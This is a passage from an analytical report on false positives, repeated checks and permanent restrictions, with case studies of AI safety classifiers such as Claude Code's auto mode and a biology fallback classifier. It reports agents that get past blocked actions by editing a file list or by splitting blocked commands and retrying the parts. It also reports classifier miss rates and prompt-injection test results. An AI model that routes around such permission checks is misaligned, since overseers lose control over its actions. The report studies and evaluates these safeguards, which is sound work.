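Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the option to wait is never worth less than zero, because someone who waits can still make the same choice later. But waiting can also cause losses that exceed the value of the option. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example: governments may be unable to recover what they spend on controls, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. An operator faces the same problem if the hold doesn't stop withdrawals and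 a thief can empty the account before the review.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's original argument also assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. A frozen account, like a blocked payment, produces no new evidence by itself, so the operator may learn nothing from the hold unless someone investigates or the owner comes forward.

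Some laws allow holds of this kind. Since October 30, 2024, British payment companies have been able to delay certain payments by up to a further 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The time limit matters because a hold does more harm the longer it lasts. In Singapore, the police can restrict the bank accounts of someone they believe is at risk of being scammed. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, the restriction can last up to 30 days, can be extended five times by up to 30 days each, and stays in force during an appeal. It could therefore last six months, which is more than a minor harm to someone who was never in danger.

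### When a miss could be catastrophic

A very low threshold can still be right when a miss would be disastrous and the restriction is mild. When Anthropic launched its AI model Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries, because the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Flagged requests went to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

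The formula supports this kind of choice. If sending a harmless question to the weaker model does 1 unit of harm and a miss does a million, the threshold is about one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion would be similar if a miss were a hundred times less harmful. The policy could also be revised, and in August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

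A much harsher measure, such as a permanent ban, should be compared with the fallback rather than with doing nothing. If a ban means a loss of 90 for an innocent user, comparing it with doing nothing gives a threshold of about 1 in 11,000 on the same numbers. But a ban adds nothing if the fallback already prevents the harm. If 1% of the harm still gets through the fallback and a ban would stop it, the threshold for a ban is about 0.9%, and more than 99% of the people banned at that score would be innocent.

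A weakness of setting the threshold by estimated harm is that a large enough estimate can justify almost any restriction on almost any suspicion. Such estimates are usually guesses, and tiny probabilities are just as hard to check. By the rule of three, confirming that a probability is below one in a million would take about three million labelled cases with no violations. Before banning people on such weak evidence, an operator would need to rule out easier ways of strengthening it, such as reviewing the few cases that matter most.

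### Limiting one kind of error

Some harms are hard to compare on a common scale. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of medical screening, where a missed cancer has to be weighed against the anxiety and pain of a false alarm. Researchers in this field often require a test to detect, say, 95% of cases and then look for the version that gives the fewest false alarms, which avoids assigning relative weights to the two harms.

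This is Neyman–Pearson classification, named after two statisticians who developed a theory of hypothesis testing. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (Simić, 2020) describes a version in which the operator sets a maximum miss rate and minimises the false-positive rate within that limit. The more traditional version, in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, limits the false-positive rate and maximises detection. Neither version requires the operator to know how harmful each type of error is or what the base rate is.

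Strictly limiting one type of error can make the other much more common. Simić tested the method on a neural network that tests whether a small sample of numbers comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve). With a 5% limit on misses, the network had a false-positive rate of 17%. Tightening the limit to 1% raised the false-positive rate to 31%.

A classifier can also miss the limit once it is in use. Huang simulated a classifier that met the 95% target exactly on its training data and found that it fell short, on average, on new data. Choosing the classifier that performs best on a limited sample favours one whose result was partly due to luck. Huang proposes correcting the threshold, while other researchers aim to meet the target with a stated high probability.

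The more basic flaw of a maximum miss rate for permanent restrictions is that it ignores how harmful a wrongful restriction is. An operator that insists on catching 95% of violators will use the same threshold whether it sends them a warning or bans them for life. If 2% of cases scoring at that threshold are violations, the operator is accepting 49 wrongful restrictions for each extra violation it catches there, whether or not it has considered that tradeoff.

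A maximum false-positive rate suits permanent restrictions better, provided that the operator considers both the penalty and the number of people affected when setting it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, points out that a fixed false-positive rate produces more wrongful blocks as harmless traffic grows.

Practice varies by field. The fraud examples above use costs, and medical screening often sets a minimum detection rate. In content moderation, the bases TSPA lists for a threshold include a limit on false positives and the number of cases that reviewers can handle. Reviewer capacity does not measure harm, and an operator that relies on it may lower its threshold simply because it has hired more staff. That is reasonable if every flagged case goes to a reviewer, but not if some cases trigger automatic bans.

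Guard models for chatbots usually run at a small false-positive rate, according to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). One guard in the paper, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content at a false-positive rate of 1%. 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

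### An example from account recovery

People who lose access to an online account may have to convince a classifier that they own it. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Bursztein (2018) drew on work at Google to explain how to tune such a system. Bursztein argues that letting a hacker in "is not an option", so the classifier should refuse doubtful claims even if it turns away more real owners. Bursztein calls a hacker's success a false positive, but this report calls it a false negative, because the system has missed an attack, and uses "false positive" for refusing the real owner.

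Invented figures in the article illustrate how break-ins rise more steeply as wrongful refusals approach zero. Reducing wrongful refusals from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the rate of break-ins from 0.3% to 0.42%. Reducing them further, to 0.1%, raises it to 2%, an increase about 13 times as large as the first.

Google made the opposite choice for Gmail's spam filter. Users hate to miss an important email but can delete a spam message in a second or two, so Google accepted a miss rate of 0.1% to keep the false-positive rate at 0.05%.

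Bursztein's advice is sound if a refused owner can try again or reach a person. If the refusal is final, the owner may lose years of messages and photographs, and a wrongful refusal is then hard to undo, as is a wrongful approval. A system can set a strict threshold for automatic approval without immediately and permanently refusing everyone who falls below it. Bursztein recommends a way to appeal, and human review when the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure.

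### Whose costs count

In Elkan's card example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20. The customer may lose much more, perhaps by missing a flight. If the combined cost is $200, the threshold for refusing a $1,000 payment rises from a 3.8% probability of fraud to about 18%. A bank that correctly minimises its own losses would still refuse payments with probabilities between those two figures.

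The same thing happens with bans. Suppose a wrongful ban does 90 units of harm and a missed violation does 10. If the operator bears only 9 of the 90 units, through lost business and complaints, but all 10 units from a missed violation, its own best threshold is 9/19, or 0.47, rather than 0.90. An operator can also be too lenient. If it bears all 90 units from a wrongful ban but only 1 of the 10 from a missed scam, because the victims are not its customers, its best threshold rises to 0.99.

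Laws can change these incentives in either direction. Germany threatened large fines for missing its 24-hour deadline to delete obviously illegal posts, as TSPA notes. This makes a miss more expensive for the operator and, without a matching penalty for wrongful deletion, encourages a lower threshold. The British rules on delayed payments work partly the other way. A draft of them, *Draft SI The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), provided for liability for any interest or charges that a delay causes the payer. Those losses are the easiest to prove, but a family that misses the purchase of a house because of a delay may lose far more.

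An operator that counts everyone's losses still has to decide how to add them up. If a wrongful ban does 90 units of harm and a missed violator does 10, stopping nine violators balances one wrongful ban. The person wrongly banned gets nothing from this and never agreed to it. But the nine violators' victims would not have agreed to their losses either, so the banned person's objection does not show that the threshold should always be higher. It does give the operator a reason to compensate people it wrongly restricts, or at least to restore what they lost.

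Mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kramár and colleagues gave false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2, and those on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. They considered occasional mistakes on the security questions acceptable. Part of the difference in weight is reasonable because fewer people ask such questions. But the classifier they selected for further tests flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions and 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. A computer security student who asked 50 such questions could expect about three flags. That might be a nuisance if each flag only blocked an answer, but it would be a serious problem if any one flag closed the account.

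How to weigh the two kinds of error is therefore partly a policy decision, and the people who build a classifier may not be the right ones to make it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of filters that keep planted documents out of the material an AI system retrieves, leaves this ratio to whoever governs the system. It tests ratios from 1 to 20, where 20 means a miss is weighed 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. With calibrated scores, those ratios correspond to thresholds from 0.50 down to about 0.05. If an operator published its ratio for each penalty, outsiders could dispute the judgement behind a ban without seeing the classifier.

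## How false positives accumulate when a restriction does not expire

A threshold that suits a single decision can eventually lock out most of the innocent people on a service if the classifier scores them repeatedly and restrictions never expire, because each person needs to be misclassified only once.

### The chance of at least one false positive

Let α be the false-positive rate and n the number of times the system checks an innocent user. The user passes one check with probability 1 − α. If errors are independent, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely, the user passes all n checks with probability (1 − α)^n. Therefore:

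chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^n

Suppose α is 0.1% and the system checks a user 50 times a day. The chance of at least one false positive is about 5% after one day, 30% after a week and 78% after 30 days. After a year it is practically certain. To keep the yearly chance to 1%, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1.8 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take more than 5 million harmless test cases with no errors.

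*Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies the formula to medical screening in the United States. A single mammogram wrongly suggests cancer in about 4.9% of healthy women. But a healthy woman who follows the official screening advice for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases has at least an 85% chance of a false positive in her lifetime. The baseline figure for men is 39%. Patients can tolerate these rates because a positive screening result normally leads to another test.

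Software agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, go through checks much faster. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews an agent's actions before they run. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one, and a session with 500 would have an 87% chance. Anthropic acknowledges that ending the session after every block would be a serious problem for long tasks. Instead, a false positive usually leads to one retry, although repeated blocks bring in a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, whether correct or not.

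Calibrating the score at each step does not control the error rate over a whole session. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) tested this in *E-valuator* with a model that estimated, after every step, the probability that an agent would answer a question correctly. They stopped the agent if the estimate ever fell below 0.4, hoping to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded. On one set of questions, they stopped 60% of them. Recalibrating the estimates did not reliably fix the problem.

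Their remedy was to calibrate on whole runs, recording the most suspicious value reached in each successful run and setting the threshold so that few of those values exceeded it. Combined with a score that accumulates evidence from step to step, this reduced wrongful stops to 31% while catching 78% of the failing runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, likewise count a false alarm whenever a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe sequence. Calibrating on whole runs works well for sessions because they end. For a permanent ban, the relevant sequence is the whole life of the account, and a new service has no complete account histories to calibrate on.

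### Absorbing states and heavy users

A permanent restriction with no appeal is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, a state that a process can enter but never leave. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless messages but leaves the sender's account open, users lose the same 0.1% of their harmless messages every month. If each block also locked the account permanently, the same filter would lock out 78% of the users in the example within 30 days.

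Most of this risk falls on the people who use a service most. Suppose each check independently has a 0.1% chance of locking an innocent user's account, and that 900 innocent users face one check a day while 100 face 50. After 30 days, the system has locked about 27 of the light users and 78 of the heavy ones. Heavy users are a tenth of the population but account for about three quarters of the wrongful locks. They are also likely to include the people with the most to lose, such as those who earn their living on the service.

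The locks also make the classifier look better than it is. In this example, the system wrongly locks almost six accounts on the first day but only about two on the thirty-first, because most of the heavy users are already locked out. An operator that watched only the daily number of complaints might conclude that an early problem had fixed itself.

In medical screening, too, more frequent testing gives more people a false positive. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modelled stool testing from age 50 to 74. About 18% of people without the disease at 50 would get a false positive if tested every two years, and about 30% if tested every year.

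### Adding a way out

Now suppose that the operator corrects its mistakes. Let λ be the rate at which the system locks innocent accounts that are currently open, and μ the rate at which the operator frees the locked ones. If L is the share locked, new locks arrive at a rate of λ(1 − L) and releases happen at a rate of μL. The share settles where the two are equal:

L = λ / (λ + μ)

The average time to release is 1/μ. In the table, every account starts open and λ is 0.001 per day, which corresponds to one check a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

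| Average time to release | Locked after one year | Locked after five years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| One year | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Never | 31% | 84% | 100% |

The long-run share of time an innocent user spends locked out depends only on the ratio of λ to μ, so halving the time to release reduces it exactly as much as halving the rate of false positives. An operator that has spent years improving its classifier may therefore find it easier to reduce this share further by speeding up appeals. Faster release helps heavy users most. At 50 checks a day, an innocent user would spend about 60% of the time locked out if release took 30 days, and about 5% if it took one day.

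Faster release shortens each lock but, unlike better accuracy, doesn't prevent any. Even if every lock lasted only a day, about 31% of innocent users would experience at least one in a year. That may be acceptable for a social media profile, where the harm grows with time, but not for a payment that has to arrive the same day.

An average time to release can also leave out people whom the operator never releases. Suppose the operator frees 90% of wrongly locked accounts within a day, while the owners of the other 10% never appeal or fail to prove their case. The average for successful appeals is a day or less, but innocent accounts still become permanently locked at a rate of 0.0001 a day. At that rate, about 4% of them are stuck after one year and 17% after five, and the share approaches 100% in the long run.

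On a real service, new accounts replace old ones and keep the total from getting that high. This makes the statistics look better without helping anyone who is locked out. If half of the locked-out users give up and open new accounts, the share of accounts that are locked may fall, but those users have still lost their old messages and contacts.

### Requiring several flags

Many platforms, Meta among them, count violations as strikes and increase the penalty as strikes add up. If false flags are independent, this protects innocent users very well. At a rate of one false flag per 1,000 days, the expected number in a year is m = 0.365. The chance of at least three is

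1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

or about 0.6%. Acting on the first flag would hit about 31% of innocent users in a year, and acting on the second would hit about 5%.

Requiring more flags gives real violators more time before they are restricted. Someone whom the system flags every ten days on average would be restricted after about 30 days under a three-flag rule, instead of about ten days under a one-flag rule. That delay is tolerable for spam but would be far too long for an offence that does great harm the first time.

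The rule's protection of innocent users also depends on old strikes expiring. If strikes never expired, about 71% of innocent users would have at least three after ten years. If the count restarted every year, about 6% would reach three in at least one of those ten years. A platform that keeps strikes indefinitely therefore makes the rule harsher for customers the longer they stay.

Strike rules can also magnify differences between groups. If members of one group receive false flags at twice the usual rate, each member's chance of three in a year rises about sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.8%. When false flags are rare, multiplying their rate by r multiplies the chance of three by almost r³. An audit that finds a twofold gap in false flags may therefore miss a much larger gap in bans.

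### When the same error repeats

These calculations assume that false flags are independent of one another. In practice, a classifier that misjudges a harmless photograph will usually misjudge it again when the owner posts it in another album. A scheduled job whose description happens to trigger a safeguard, like Loukides's daily news routine, can trigger it again every morning. A classifier that misreads a person's dialect can flag that person repeatedly, because the dialect appears in almost everything they write.

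There is strong evidence that classifiers produce more false positives for some dialects than for others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless image requests in five dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the requests in standard American English, 32.4% of the same requests in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English.

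Kim and colleagues also tested whether any unusual text would have the same effect. They added random typing errors until a separate model measured the text as differing from the original by as much as the dialect version did. The typing errors did not explain the extra flags, so the filter was reacting to features of the dialect itself. However, this filter flagged fewer harmless requests in Jamaican English than in standard English, and OpenAI's moderation tool tended to miss more harmful requests in some dialects.

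An invented example shows how this affects a strike rule. Innocent users still average one false flag per 1,000 days each, but 1% of them receive all the false flags, about one every ten days each.

| Flags needed within a year | Innocent users hit if errors are independent | Innocent users hit if 1% receive all the errors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 1% |
| Two | 5% | 1% |
| Three | 0.6% | 1% |

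If the system acts on the first flag, errors concentrated on a few people harm fewer people than errors spread evenly. But requiring a second or third flag protects almost none of those few, because anyone who gets one false flag soon gets the rest. An operator that knows only its average false-positive rate can't tell which column describes its service.

According to *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, 4.1% of women had a false positive in the first round of breast screening. Ten independent rounds at that rate would give a cumulative risk of 34%, but the estimated risk over ten rounds was 18.2%, because the rate was lower in later rounds. The cumulative risk was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for the others.

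### What a second flag is worth

In the earlier example of ten million accounts, the classifier flagged 950 violators and 9,999 innocent accounts. Suppose the operator runs the check again and restricts only those flagged twice. If the errors were independent, the second check would flag about 903 of the violators and ten of the innocent accounts, raising precision from 9% to 99%. If instead half the false positives recurred, it would flag about 5,000 innocent accounts, and precision would be about 15%.

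Half is a realistic figure for at least one kind of test. *Comparison of seven commercial SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care antigen tests* found that about half of false positives recurred when the laboratory tested the same sample again. *Continuous false positive results by SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen testing* (Galipeau, Xavier and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case, a woman who kept testing positive on a rapid test even though she didn't have COVID-19. More rapid tests would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion. A laboratory test for the virus's genetic material and a blood test for antibodies, which work differently from the rapid test, ruled the infection out.

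Switching brands also helped in the comparison of antigen tests, where only one of the 15 samples that produced a false positive did so with two brands. AI models may be less independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Answering legal questions differs from moderation, but an operator should not assume that a second model's agreement settles a case.

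A better method can reduce false positives even with the same evidence. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick decision, which alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. It then reasons through the actions it flagged, which lowers the rate to 0.4%. But in a small sample of real cases, this second step also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how far errors are from independent by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were unrelated. If two employers' software each wrongly rejects 1% of applicants, unrelated errors would make both reject 1 in 10,000. If both actually reject 1 in 200, the ratio is 50. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often,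 while building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found such shared failures in commercial services too, and improving the models mostly did not reduce them.

An operator can calculate the same ratio for its own repeated checks. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases, and 0.05% are flagged by both of two checks, the ratio is 500.

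### How one mistake becomes several strikes

A strike system can count one mistake several times. Suppose an operator updates its classifier and rescans old posts. If the new version misreads a harmless phrase that someone with a clean record has used in three posts, that person gets three strikes overnight. If the system also uses earlier strikes to calculate the score, the first error makes the next more likely. A reviewer who clears only one of the posts leaves two strikes from the same mistake in place.

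*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured a similar feedback effect in software that monitors industrial machines. The software compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with recent estimates it has accepted. If it wrongly rejects a genuine change, its record stays out of date, so it may reject the next estimates too. On one set of simulated aircraft engines, a threshold chosen to reject 5% of normal readings rejected 14%.

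Consecutive readings also overlapped almost completely, so they were far from independent. After Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the histories of whole machines, the software rejected 2.7% of normal readings across all their test data. But the 5% target limits only the average false positive rate, and the rate for a particular machine could be much higher.

For accounts, a simple improvement is to group flags by cause, so that repeated flags on the same photograph or phrase count once and clearing one clears them all. The operator must then decide when two flags share a cause. Grouping would also benefit a real offender who reposts the same scam a hundred times, unless a reviewer confirms the first violation.

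### Label creep

Information-flow control, a computer security technique, has a long-studied problem with the same one-way structure. It attaches labels such as "public" or "confidential" to data and restricts what a program can do after reading it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. Over time the label can rise but not fall, so the program loses more and more permissions. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) calls this label creep and says it ends in a computation that "can no longer do anything useful".

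An AI agent with a memory is especially prone to accumulating false positives. If an AI office assistant reads a salary file in the morning, then under the strictest rules everything it writes afterwards is confidential, and it can't send a visitor directions to the building that afternoon. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that giving a model's answer the labels of everything it has read is safe but may be too cautious, because the answer may depend on only a small part of that material. One alternative is to find the messages that influenced the answer and regenerate it from those alone.

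In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents whose labels could only rise. They measured the share of actions that were sensitive or took place under a sensitive label. That share fell when they used more agents or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But even the best arrangement didn't prevent the loss, so they concluded that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. The simulations used invented tasks and no AI model, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown.

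In that simulation every label was correct. If a fallible classifier assigns the labels, false positives accumulate according to the formula for repeated checks. A classifier that wrongly marks 1% of harmless documents as confidential has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 such documents. One such error restricts the agent from then on, even if every later label is correct. A false negative is less persistent, because the next document correctly marked as confidential raises the label. The system therefore tends to become too restrictive over time, even if the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often.

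Letting the classifier also lower labels would reduce this drift, but an attacker could then try to fool it into releasing secrets. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for groups of agents, a model's explanation can support a label, but only a separate rule written in advance can remove one. This blocks the attack, but a false label stays in place if no rule covers it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much sensitive information a piece of data probably carries, instead of a yes or no. These would preserve the classifier's uncertainty for longer, but the system would still need a threshold to decide whether to send an email.

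Another approach prevents the label from rising. The 2015 system lets a program raise its label temporarily for one calculation and keep the result in a protected container. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to AI agents. An agent can create a disposable copy of itself to read an untrusted web page. The copy can return only an answer of an approved form, such as a choice from a fixed list, and the original keeps its permissions. A malicious page could still make the copy choose the wrong answer from the list.

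Once the label has risen, Kravchenko and colleagues let an authorised person or program approve one exact action without lowering the label for later ones. They also limit how much trust a classifier can assign to data from an unlabelled source. This limit guards against false negatives but doesn't help when the classifier marks harmless data as suspicious. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs, and the system's utility scores were between 64% and 91%.

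## Blocks, downgrades and lockouts in AI products

Companies that provide AI chatbots and agents run classifiers on users' requests and agents' actions. A flag may block a single action or close someone's account. The four usual responses to a flag differ mainly in their lasting effects.

| Response | Usual trigger | What persists | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A flag on something an agent is about to do | A record of the block and a running count | The agent finds another way, or the user permits the action |
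| Use a weaker model | A flag on a request | A less capable answer | The user asks something else or gets approved access |
| Lock the session | Flagged material that stays in the conversation | Every later request fails | The user starts again and loses the old session's context |
| Disable the account | One serious flag or several lesser ones | Loss of all sessions, settings and stored work | The company accepts an appeal |

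Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has two systems that are easy to confuse. Auto mode checks whether an agent's actions go beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's usage safeguards check whether the user is seeking help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A false positive in auto mode usually leads to one retry. Users complain that a false positive in the safeguards can end a session.

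### Blocking one action in auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic, which probably means many were clicking without reading. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier. It began as a research preview, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using only in isolated environments. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

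An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. Calls that only read or search files run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the user can review them later with version control software, which keeps earlier versions of each file. All other calls go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could influence the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier calls because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

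After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The user can also mark the blocked action for a retry, add a rule that permits such actions, or say more exactly what they want. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, have no exceptions in auto mode, so to take an action they block, the user has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

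After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or shuts down if it is running unattended. A run of false positives can therefore mean a few extra clicks for a developer who is present, while a developer who left it running overnight can lose a whole night's work.

Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless calls it checks. If these errors were independent, locking a session on its first block would wrongly lock about a third of sessions with 100 harmless checked calls. Requiring three blocks in a row would reduce that to about 6 in a million. But an agent often retries something similar after a block, and the classifier may repeat its mistake. If each retry had a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked and the agent kept retrying, about 10% of all sessions with 100 harmless checked calls would reach three blocks in a row.

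Successful actions don't reset the limit of twenty. At 0.4%, a harmless session would reach it after about 5,000 checked calls on average, so the limit mainly affects very long tasks.

### Comparing auto mode with human approval

Anthropic measured its false-positive rates, 8.5% for the quick first stage and 0.4% for both stages together, on tool calls that its own employees made in real use. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

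Whether such a classifier is good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

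| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. Using both would have caught six more commands than the classifier alone.

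The study is good evidence that people stop reading repetitive requests, though developers may take more care with their own code than testers do with an artificial project. It measured only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Judging the classifier therefore requires both the 89% and the false-positive rate from ordinary work.

The rule that returns control to the user after three blocks is an effective way out of a false positive because people approve nearly everything, but this also makes it a weak defence when the blocks were correct. Someone who knows about the three blocks will probably look more closely than the testers did, though the study included no such warning.

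### Why an independent test found far more errors

An outside test of the same classifier produced much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. The requests cover four tasks: deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In each case, some targets belonged to the user and others, often with very similar names, did not. A fixed rule defined which ones the agent could act on.

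The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| File edits it did not check | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0% | 100% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 19.8% | 81.0% |

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from the exemption for edits inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list of files instead, which had the same effect in the test. Auto mode let these edits through without a check. The exemption makes sense for ordinary program code, which a developer can restore, but it makes less sense for a file that controls a live system.

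The rest of the difference comes mostly from the choice of cases. In everyday programming, most harmless actions look nothing like dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to determine whose job or branch the agent was acting on. It often lacks the evidence for that, because it isn't given the results of earlier calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own data, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark from the user as permission.

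Among the actions that the classifier checked on this benchmark, it blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was safe. Some of the false positives were repeats, because the agent broke up blocked commands and retried the parts separately. Still, a rule that locked the session after a block would have been no better than chance at picking out the unsafe actions among those checked.

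The classifier blocked more often when the target was high-impact, such as a service that customers were using. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% for low-impact targets to 34.8% for high-impact ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The agent safely completed 42 requests with auto mode and 38 without it, a small gain measured from a single run of each request.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, and neither set should replace the other. A developer who mostly edits and tests code can expect a rate nearer to 0.4%. Someone who gives an agent a vague instruction to tidy up shared servers can expect more errors of both kinds. The benchmark describes the classifier as it was in April 2026. Another AI model labelled the actions, and its labels matched a human's in 44 of 50 cases.

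Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the changes with artificial attacks and found that the classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12%. The test didn't measure whether the classifier blocks fewer safe actions.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which outside material contained hostile instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the gap came from the models rather than the classifiers.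 OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review. Like the study of human testers, this test counted missed attacks but not wrongful blocks.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It launched with the very broad biology classifier described earlier, which sent flagged questions to the weaker Opus 5.

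Biology is difficult for such a classifier because good and bad uses can involve the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can also describe dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore added a safety margin, a band of requests that the system sends to the weaker model even though they are very likely harmless.

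Anthropic's August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company consulted internal and outside experts on the new rules. Patients can now usually get help with lab results, students with coursework, and doctors with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5.

A classifier that flagged less of everything would also produce fewer fallbacks, so the 85% figure alone doesn't prove that accuracy improved. Anthropic says it also checked that the new version still generally flags harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. That check makes better accuracy more likely, but the published figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

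The answer also depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to catch dual-use research. When a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus falls back to Opus 5, the classifier has applied the policy correctly, but the researcher still gets a weaker answer. Better training can't remove this kind of false positive, because it comes from the policy. Anthropic instead offers separate access to life scientists whose work it has verified.

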